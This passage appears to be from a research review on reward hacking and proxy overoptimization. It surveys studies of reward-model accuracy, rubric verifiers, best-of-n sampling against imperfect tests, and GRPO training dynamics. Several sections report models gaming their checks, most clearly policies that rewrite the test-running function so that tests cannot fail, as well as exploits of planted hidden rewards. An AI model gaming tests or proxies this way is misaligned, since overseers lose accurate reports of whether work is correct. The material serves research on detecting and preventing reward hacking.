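Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models in *RewardBench 2* on 1,865 prompts, most of which require the model to pick the one correct response out of four. They then compared the benchmark scores with results from two uses of the reward models. In the first, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The average quality of the chosen responses correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score. In the second, they trained that policy with PPO against 17 of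 the reward models. The policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training.

| Reward model started from | Training prompts | Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Tulu model | Include those used in PPO | 9 | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| A Tulu model | Differ from those used in PPO | 2 | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Include those used in PPO | 3 | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

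The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models. The best-of-16 and PPO results come from different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable with each other.

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among the unchanged policy's outputs. But training the policy with them raised its score by at most 2.3 points, compared with at least 5.4 for the Tulu-based models in the first row. The policy trained with the reward model that had the highest benchmark score ended at 54.5, about the same as the 54.2 reached with a deliberately poor reward model. The poor model's benchmark score was 21.9, below the 25% expected from guessing on most questions.

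This looks like accuracy that holds near the base policy and fails farther away, but unfamiliar responses may not be the reason. One of the Llama-based reward models was trained on the same comparisons as six of the Tulu-based ones, yet the policy ended at 56.4 with the Llama-based model and at 59.5 or more with each of the six. The difference probably comes from the model that each reward model started from. Those starting models are fairly similar in one sense, because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same pretrained network and differ only in their later training.

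These results also do not establish reward hacking. Malik and colleagues reported only the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline. A policy can also fail to improve because the reward gives it little to learn from. They cite earlier work which found that how well training works depends on how much a reward model's scores vary across a policy's outputs, as well as on the reward model's accuracy.

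### Retraining the proxy on the policy's new outputs

If unfamiliar outputs are the problem, new comparisons between those outputs should help. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 million parameters and a gold reward model of 7 billion. Each of four rounds had the same steps:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
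2. The gold model labels the better response in each pair.
3. A new proxy trains on the comparisons.
4. The policy returns to its original fine-tuned version and trains against the new proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO.

In the first round, average gold reward became negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the base model. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, though pooling also gives the proxy more data, which helps regardless of where the data come from. But a proxy trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also kept gold reward from collapsing. It had no more data than the first proxy, so the source of the comparisons must have made the difference.

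Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest scores. The two distributions grew more alike at first, then diverged again at high KL in every round, fastest in the first round. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a gap between proxy and gold reward remained after the fourth.

When each round started from the previous round's policy instead of the original, a policy that had overoptimized often did not recover. With the simplest version of this approach, average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy no longer producing enough different outputs for a better proxy to reinforce.

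### Rubric graders and wrongly credited criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked a proxy's errors throughout training. The proxy was a language model, called the verifier, that checked each answer against a list of criteria for that question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier.

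Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, as their reference. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both. Every 25 training steps, they examined the criteria that the verifier credited but had not credited at the previous check. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so their figures probably understate the errors.

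| Verifier | Subject | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint. A larger starting model made little difference. For policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters trained in medicine with the weaker verifier, the share of wrong credits also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

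A rising share of wrong credits doesn't by itself show that the verifier became less accurate. Suppose that between two checks the policy learns to meet 15 new criteria and the verifier wrongly credits 10 others, so 40% of the new credits are wrong. If the policy then runs out of easy improvements and learns to meet only 5 new criteria by the next check, while the verifier still wrongly credits 10, the share rises to 67%.

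The types of error also occurred in nearly the same proportions throughout training and for both verifiers. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit into three groups. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the specific claim. If unfamiliar answers had caused new kinds of error, these proportions would probably have shifted. More likely, training produced more answers that exploited errors the verifier was already making, though categories this broad could hide some change.

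A better verifier did not fix the rubric itself. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, a panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded things an answer should contain, and only 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding faults. As training progressed, answers became much longer and contained more false claims. This resembles Gao and colleagues' example of length. Adding relevant facts may improve a short answer, but a rubric that mostly checks whether things are included keeps rewarding additions after they stop helping.

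### Which distance separates hacked responses

A reward model computes a score from an internal representation of each response, not from the probabilities that KL divergence compares. The representations can therefore change very little when the probabilities change a lot, or the reverse.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measured distance inside a reward model. Theirs had an information bottleneck, which compresses each prompt and response into a vector and discourages the vector from carrying information that doesn't help predict human preferences. They collected the vectors of responses from the policy before reinforcement learning and computed the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The Mahalanobis distance of a response with vector s is

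D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response is from the mean, relative to how much ordinary responses vary in each direction. Suppose ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the two directions are uncorrelated. A response 5 units from the mean in the first direction has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5, while a response 1 unit away in the second has a distance of 10. The first response would rank as more unusual under Euclidean distance.

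Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify hacked responses by common signs such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. Across four language models and three main sets of prompts, hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the trained policy's other responses, which stayed close to the original policy's responses. They also compared distance measures on one model and one set of prompts. Euclidean distances overlapped heavily between hacked and normal responses, and cosine distance, which considers only a vector's direction, was close to zero for nearly all responses.

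The pattern also depended on the reward model, since unusual responses were not reliably hacked ones in the internal space of an ordinary reward model without the bottleneck. The labels may exaggerate the pattern, because a repetitive or overcautious response is likely to be unusual whether or not the reward model overrates it. Distance from the base model can therefore predict hacking under one measure but not another, so general claims about distance need to specify the measure.

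The choice of distance measure also affects how well a penalty works. Miao and colleagues compared a penalty on Mahalanobis distance with the usual KL penalty, using Llama2-7B and the same bottleneck reward model. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the Mahalanobis version's responses in 57% of comparisons and the KL version's in 13%, with ties in the rest. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 30% and 24%.

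In their experiments, the bottleneck reward model for Llama2-7B was about as accurate as the ordinary one on held-out helpfulness comparisons from the training source (73.7% against 73.6%), but more accurate on the original RewardBench, which neither had trained on (68.7% against 64.9%). With no penalty in either case, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the bottleneck model on 58.5% of helpfulness prompts and the one trained with the ordinary model on 13.9%. Better accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons may explain much of this advantage, though the bottleneck could have helped in other ways.

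Some measures of unfamiliarity would miss the responses that matter most, those that the reward model greatly overrates. LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar text with an energy score, −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses in a pair. Low energy counts as familiar, and high rewards produce low energy, so an overrated response would look familiar.

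Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with a measure that uses no verifier. They placed the rubric in the policy's instructions, sampled answers, and calculated how much less likely those answers were without the rubric. This estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and without it. The divergence narrowed as the panel's scores improved, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. It therefore indicated when to stop training, which the weak verifier's rising reward did not.

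### Designs that leave a predictor's data

Engineers face a similar problem when they have measurements of past designs but can't test new ones. In offline model-based optimization, they train a predictor on the measurements and search for a design with a high predicted value. The search often starts from a known design and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the prediction. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on seven tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score was the true value of the best one, averaged over eight trials.

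| Task | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Body of an ant-like robot | 0.565 | 0.293 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 1.035 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 |
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 |
| DNA that binds a given protein | 0.439 | 0.977 |
| DNA sequence for ribosome loading | 0.593 | 0.695 |

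On the ant-like robot, even the best of 128 proposals was far worse than a design already in the data. According to Trabucco and colleagues, such failures happen because workable designs can occupy a thin region of a space with many dimensions, and a predictor's overestimates draw the search out of that region. But leaving the data sometimes led to better designs. Plain gradient ascent beat the best known design on five of the seven tasks, although its margin on the hopping robot was much smaller than the variation between trials. The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, since the superconductor task had 86 and the ant-like robot only 60.

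Their remedy adds a term to the predictor's training. Starting from known designs, they run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current predictor. The added term lowers predictions for the designs this search reaches and raises them for known designs, so it penalizes only the unfamiliar designs that a search for high scores would find. Averaged over the tasks on a normalized scale, the method scored 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent. Its designs also kept their true value better as the number of search steps grew.

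### Selection or unfamiliarity

Selecting for high reward can lower true quality even if the reward model does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from the base model. This can happen if the reward model's errors have heavy enough tails, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also concludes, or if large errors tend to come with low quality, which Kwa and colleagues suspect is true of reward models.

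Unfamiliarity and selection can also reinforce each other. Unfamiliarity makes the errors larger in both directions, and selection then favors the overestimates. In the normal model used above for LeVine and colleagues' accuracies, error makes up a fraction 1 − ρ² of the amount by which a selected output's score exceeds the average, which is 58% for the familiar responses and 78% for the translated ones. A test on randomly chosen unfamiliar responses would not measure the effect of selection, which may be why the drop in accuracy looks so mild.

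Researchers could separate the causes by comparing base-policy and trained-policy outputs that have the same proxy score on the same prompts. The two groups should have about the same average gold reward if only selection matters, but the trained policy's outputs should usually be worse if unfamiliarity adds errors.

Gao and colleagues came close to making this comparison, but their results are mixed. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached similar gold reward at equal proxy reward, despite very different KL, which favors selection as the explanation. But in their runs with a KL penalty, gold reward followed distance more closely than it followed the proxy score.

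Wolf and colleagues' latest 1,000 comparisons made the proxy more reliable far from the base policy. But those comparisons came from a policy that had already trained against the previous proxy, so they corrected the proxy on both unfamiliar responses and overrated ones. This experiment, too, leaves open how much of the benefit comes from familiarity alone. Labeling 1,000 pairs equally far from the base policy, but not selected for their scores, would show this.

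## Repeated sampling against imperfect tests on easy and hard problems

Training against a proxy both changes a model's outputs and selects for the proxy's errors, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Repeated sampling avoids this problem by keeping the model fixed. The model attempts a problem many times, a fixed test suite accepts or rejects each attempt, and a stricter check sorts the accepted attempts into correct solutions and false positives. The model's chance of a correct solution (p) and its chance of a false positive (q) therefore stay the same across attempts. Researchers can estimate both for each problem by counting, then check whether false positives make up a larger share of accepted solutions where p is small.

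### How rare correct solutions are

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem from a range of models. On CodeContests, which consists of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B was correct on 0.02% of single attempts but solved 7.1% of the problems when given 10,000 attempts at each. If nearly all its successes fell on those problems, its average success rate on them was about 0.3%, which puts the target 5.9 nats from the base model.

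A model's average success rate doesn't show how much problems differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem on 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Iyengar calculated from the same samples that the true figure is 61%. It is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Finding a rare correct answer among many attempts is also a separate task from producing one. As attempts per MATH problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues tried choosing one answer by majority vote, by reward model, or by a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Since accuracy didn't fall, this is a missed gain rather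 than reward hacking.

### False positives under short test suites

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that weaker models' accepted solutions are wrong more often. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems whose original tests are known to miss errors. The original tests were the verifier, and much fuller suites for the same problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, were the gold reward. Each model made at least 200 attempts per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

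One problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a version that also converts each number to an integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. It passes the original tests because they contain only integers. Most of the false positives examined were mistakes of this kind that the tests happened to miss, not attempts to cheat.

Models with lower single-attempt accuracy had a larger share of accepted programs that failed the fuller tests, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. These failures limit what sampling can achieve, because with unlimited attempts a model's accuracy on a problem approaches p/(p + q), as derived earlier. For many of the weaker models, this limit, averaged over all problems, was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

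More attempts never reduce the number of correct answers in this setting, but they produce more false positives, which may do harm. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct program a value of 1, each false positive a negative value, and no answer a value of zero. When a false positive had a value of −4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero.

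The Code Llama and Command families fitted this pattern less well. Their false-positive rate rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, so the best number of attempts was much higher when false positives carried a small penalty. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Why later acceptances are less reliable

The false-positive rate rises with more attempts because a model usually passes the tests on easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. The earlier example of prompts with p = 0.4 and p = 0 shows the same shift.

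Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Llama solves easy problems, which make up 58% of the total, with probability 0.87 per attempt, and hard problems, the other 42%, with probability 0.13. For both groups, the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. Sampling stops at the first accepted program. These values give the following results:

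| Attempt | Hard share of problems still open | Chance of a correct program | Chance of a false positive | False share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% | 58% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 13% | 22% | 62% |

Another attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of a correct program exceeds the chance of a false positive multiplied by the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a correct program. If the harm equals the benefit, it is best to stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best, and if it is more than about five times the benefit, even the first attempt is not worthwhile.

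False positives make up 4% of acceptances on the easy problems and 63% on the hard ones. In this model, the difference comes entirely from p, because the tests accept the same fraction of wrong programs on both. The hypothesis relies on this assumption for pass-or-fail rewards, so it matters whether real tests satisfy it.

### How often tests accept wrong answers

Iyengar reanalyzed the HumanEval and MBPP samples and added CodeContests, running 80,403 programs against both the public tests and the full set. Iyengar presents the result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. On HumanEval, this share rose with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models. On MBPP, the correlation was 0.95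 across 10 models, and the share also rose with ability across the three models tested on CodeContests.

Both results can be true. Suppose a weak model is correct on 10% of attempts and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, while a strong model is correct on 87% and the tests accept 31% of its wrong ones. False positives are then 1.4% of the weak model's attempts and 4% of the strong model's. But false positives make up 12% of the weak model's accepted programs and only 4% of the strong model's, because the weak model produces so few correct programs.

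The weak model is 2.2 nats farther from the target than the strong model is, and 1.1 nats farther from the exploit. So assuming a constant acceptance rate overstates the disadvantage of weak models, but they still have one. Their acceptance rate is probably lower because they make cruder mistakes, which even short tests catch.

The acceptance rate can also vary with the problem. Iyengar found that a language model judging software fixes was more lenient on easy problems than on hard ones. A judge that becomes stricter as problems get harder would offset some of the effect of a smaller p.

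Shared errors among judges were not worst on the harder questions either. A third of wrong answers to MATH-500, a subset of MATH, were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using the majority of nine judgments instead of one lowered the achievable share of correct answers among those accepted on 61% of these problems. On GPQA, graduate-level science questions that were much harder for the answering model, it raised that share on 86% of problems.

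With reward models, whether a stronger model's wrong answers pass more often may depend on how developers set the threshold. At a fixed threshold, wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct passed more often than wrong answers from the 8B version with 16 of 19 reward models. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, the 70B version's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. The reward models had given higher scores to all the larger model's answers, right and wrong. Developers can't make the same adjustment to a pass-or-fail test suite because it has no threshold.

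### The same model on easy and hard problems

Weak and strong models differ in their distance to the target, but also in their training data, the mistakes they make, and perhaps whether they have seen the benchmark's tests. *Mining or Synthesis?* avoids these other differences by following one model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics problems of different difficulty. The verifier compared only the final answer with a reference answer. The researchers grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected response. Under smaller budgets, every response was rejected. Three mathematicians with doctorates then checked 100 accepted responses from each group without knowing which group each came from.

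| Attempts needed | False positives, human check | False positives, stricter of two model judges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% |

With 100 responses per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is too large to be chance. The two model judges each checked 1,000 responses per group and found the same order. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the comparison between models, because every group uses the same model and verifier.

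The standard for a correct solution is stricter here than in the coding studies. Many of the false positives shown as examples reach the right number through reasoning with missing or irrelevant steps, and a user who only wants the number might not mind. Faulty reference answers also cause some false positives. One problem asked for two values, but its reference solution gave only one.

Brown and colleagues found much less of this on GSM8K, which is easier. They read 105 chains of reasoning that had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to an accepted answer. On problems the model solved more than 75% of the time, all 30 chains were sound. On problems it solved between 10% and 75% of the time, 5 of 60 were unsound. On problems it solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 were sound, one was unsound, and the other three came from a problem whose reference answer was wrong. These results point in the same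 direction as *Mining or Synthesis?*, but without the mislabeled problem, only 1 in 12 chains on the hardest problems was unsound.

The mislabeled problem shows how an error in the verifier can make a problem look difficult. It was the only GSM8K problem for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never produced an accepted answer in 10,000 attempts. Because its label is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer, and any answer it accepts is a false positive.

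In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), models repaired programs that were already nearly correct. On problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, of 216 repairs that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, 4 (1.85%) were wrong. The paper cites a false-positive rate of 6.5% for LiveCodeBench itself, from a sample of 101. It suggests that the rate is lower for repairs because they usually change little, so even weak tests have only a small difference to check. This fits the idea that starting near the target makes a proxy safer, although both samples contain only a few errors.

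### Hard problems or poor tests

Stroebl and colleagues found that problems with poor tests produced much of the relationship between accuracy and false positives. They counted a problem's tests as poor if fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct. By this definition, 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems had poor tests, and the relationship was steeper on these problems.

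That measure can't separate poor tests from hard problems. Suppose the tests for two problems each accept 5% of wrong programs. If models solve the first problem half the time, 95% of the programs that pass are correct. If they solve the second 10% of the time, only 69% of the passing programs are correct, so the second problem counts as poorly tested even though its tests are equally strict. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare problems with similar p but different acceptance rates for wrong programs, and the reverse. They could also rate difficulty by the average pass rate across several models, as *Variation in Verification* (2025) does, and compare models on problems of the same difficulty.

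Some tests are poor regardless of a problem's difficulty. SWE-bench asks models to fix reported issues in real software projects and checks the fixes with the projects' own tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that some of these tests never run the code affected by a fix, while others run it but accept behavior that only looks right. *UTBoost* (2025) generated additional tests and found 23 problems with insufficient tests in SWE-bench Lite and 26 in SWE-bench Verified. On those problems, 28.4% of the 599 previously accepted fixes in Lite were wrong, as were 15.7% of the 584 in Verified. Because the errors are concentrated in so few problems, a few badly tested hard problems could make difficulty appear to have a general effect.

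Brown and colleagues describe two other kinds of faulty test. One kind gives inconsistent results for the same code, and it affected 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite. Two of these problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. Some generated fixes didn't sort the output, so they passed only when the items happened to come out in the expected order. A lucky pass like this becomes more likely with more attempts.

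In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but their tests accept only one. Rejecting correct programs lowers the measured success rate, so the model seems farther from the target than it is. It also raises the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If tests reject half of all correct programs and accept as many wrong ones as before, the ratio of correct to wrong programs among those accepted falls by half.

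### When a graded score turns harmful

When a graded score is used to pick the final answer, more attempts can reduce the number of correct answers, because a wrong answer with a higher score can displace a correct one. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested a search in which a learned verifier chose which partial solutions a model continued. The search beat plain repeated sampling when samples were few but fell behind as their number grew, and it fell further behind on difficult problems and on problems unlike the training data.

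But the point at which best-of-n becomes harmful need not depend on how rare correct answers are. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, assume that correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and wrong answers have scores with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. The highest of m such scores is about μ + σ√(2 log m). If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one at about

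n = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²) )

The success rate p does not appear in this formula because it changes the number of correct answers only by a constant factor, which barely changes √(2 log m) when n is very large. Yano and colleagues note that the formula gives a rough scale, not the exact peak.

An example is clearer for moderate n. Suppose correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25. The formula gives about 3,000 samples, but accuracy peaks much earlier, after a few dozen, whether half of answers are correct or only one in a thousand. The peak comes at about twice as many samples in the second case. Rarity has a much larger effect on peak accuracy, which is nearly 75% in the first case and about 0.3% in the second. These results assume that the two score distributions are the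 same on easy and hard problems, which may not be true of real reward models.

### Repeated sampling in robot control

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm. A fixed policy proposed N short sequences of actions, and a verifier predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The robot followed the highest-scoring sequence for five steps, then repeated the process. The researchers introduced errors into the verifier's predictions by adding noise to object positions or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. An accurate simulator supplied the gold reward.

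In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, the verifier overestimated how strongly the arm would respond. As N rose from 30 to 75, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so the fall from 41 safe completions to 35 could be chance. With 18 repetitions per task instead of 10, safe completion fell from 77% to 64% over the same increase in N.

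Khattar and colleagues chose this group after seeing the results. It is also not a clear case of reward hacking through overoptimization, because the average predicted reward fell too between N = 30 and N = 75. A second group, which involved avoiding obstacles, dropped from 34% to 14% between N = 30 and N = 50, then partly recovered at N = 75. This pattern was weaker with more repetitions. Across all 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, raising N from 1 to 75 slightly improved safe completion, from 43.8% to 47.0%. An accurate verifier raised it to 49.8%.

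A frying pan placement task fits the definition of hacking better. With noisy object positions, predicted reward rose from 0.119 to 0.196 as N went from 5 to 75, while the gold reward of the chosen actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task safely with the noisy verifier, but always did with an accurate one.

The researchers also counted unsafe actions that the verifier had predicted to be safe. For the noisy verifier, they used a rule that considers only actions predicted to be safe, and applied it to the first 5 of the same saved proposals and then to all 75. The number of decisions that led to an unsafe action rose from 95 to 161. Part of this increase may be because the count leaves out decisions where the rule found no apparently safe action, which happened 268 times with 5 proposals and never with 75.

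Khattar and colleagues did not report how often the policy proposes a good action on each task, so we can learn little from their results about distance to the target. The two groups with the clearest reversals came from opposite ends of the benchmark's difficulty scale. The group labeled harder had the higher rate of safe completion at N = 30 (82% compared with 34%), so the benchmark's labels are a poor substitute for measured success rates.

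## Reinforcement learning with loopholes: task difficulty and training recipe

Unlike repeated sampling, reinforcement learning updates the model after every batch of attempts, changing how often it solves a problem correctly and how often it exploits a loophole. An exploit that starts in one attempt in a hundred can therefore end up in nearly all of them. How fast it spreads depends partly on how many correct attempts compete with it for reinforcement, and the model produces few of those on hard problems.

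### One update on a hard problem and on an easier one

GRPO reinforces each attempt in a group in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Attempts with negative advantages become less likely. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, a pass has an advantage of √(failures/passes) and a failure has an advantage of −√(passes/failures).

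Suppose one of 16 attempts passes by using an exploit. On a hard problem, the other 15 all fail, while on an easier one, eight of the other 15 are correct.

| | Exploit alone | Exploit and eight correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Advantage of the exploit | 3.87 | 0.88 |
| Advantage of each correct attempt | – | 0.88 |
| Advantage of each failure | −0.26 | −1.13 |
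| Exploit's share of the positive weight | 100% | 11% |

The same exploit gets 4.4 times as much weight on the hard problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the whole update equals

standard deviation × (mean gradient of passing attempts − mean gradient of failing attempts)

where an attempt's gradient is the change in the model's parameters that would raise its probability fastest. On the hard problem the first mean is the exploit's gradient alone. On the easier one, correct attempts supply eight ninths of it. Part of the difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant without that division, gives the exploit advantages of 0.94 and 0.44, so the ratio falls from 4.4 to 2.1.

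If no attempt is correct, the update gets stronger as the exploit spreads, until half the attempts use it, and then weakens. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.24 when one attempt in 16 uses the exploit, 0.43 when four do, 0.50 when eight do and zero when all 16 do. At that point every attempt earns the same reward, so training on this problem can no longer move the model back toward honest solutions. A group in which every attempt fails also produces no update, so a hard problem affects training only once an attempt solves it or uses an exploit.

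### Reducing the supply of honest reward

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports less hacking on easier problems. All unmonitored training runs ended up hacking when the model initially solved 20% of the problems, compared with 60% of runs when it initially solved 49%.

Easy problems can differ from hard ones in ways besides difficulty, such as the quality of their tests. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, avoided this confound by directly changing how much reward was available for honest solutions. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode programming exercises and let the models rewrite the function that runs the tests.

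Both models went through the same three stages with each of five random seeds. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts, but most of these attempts earned little reward because the new tests still checked the program, which failed them. From then until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. After that, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that can't fail. Counting every early rewrite would therefore make the exploit look closer to the base policy than it was.

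When Wu and Tang replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly until the end of training. Llama, which solved fewer of them, still learned to hack. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. Hacking became dominant sooner in both models when the limit was lower.

Such a limit doesn't change the problems, tests, loophole or base policy, so its effect can't come from hard problems having weaker tests. This is strong evidence that hacking starts sooner when honest reward is scarce. However, the limit only imitates a rare target, because the model initially produces correct attempts as often as before, but some of them no longer count.

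### Does an exploit's initial frequency predict when it takes over?

The distance to the exploit should matter too, and Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reported a simple relationship. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote short texts and earned a hidden reward for including a particular word. The results below are for stories about an ancient forest, with a separate run for each word.

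| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Distance to the exploit (nats) | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 2.5 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 4.2 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 5.4 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 5.8 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 6.5 | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when its run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concluded that a model can learn any exploit it sometimes produces, and that rarity only delays this. A delay makes sense because each step used 128 outputs, so "Tuesday" would at first have appeared in only about one step in five. But the three lowest starting percentages equal one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories. If the sample was that small, the true order of those three words is uncertain.

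Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the visible task, which was to satisfy a list of writing constraints. The hidden word was "silver" each time.

| Visible task | Score on the visible task | Steps until half the texts had the word |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy every constraint at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Satisfy only the easiest constraint | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Satisfy any one constraint | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
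| Average over all constraints | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven constraints | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking came soonest on the task that the model could hardly ever do, as the hypothesis predicts. It also came somewhat sooner on trivial tasks than on moderately hard ones, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. This is probably because the total reward was a weighted sum of the task score and the hidden reward, so using the word raised the reward even for a perfect answer. With a test suite, cheating usually adds nothing if a program already passes every test honestly, so easy problems shouldn't encourage hacking in this way.

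Planted exploits can also differ in how naturally they fit the task. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) built eight biases into a judge and found that the onset of hacking varied widely among them, which it linked to how entangled each bias was with the task. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, onset ranged from 68 to 478 steps. The model took longer to exploit the less entangled biases, and it never exploited two of the eight.

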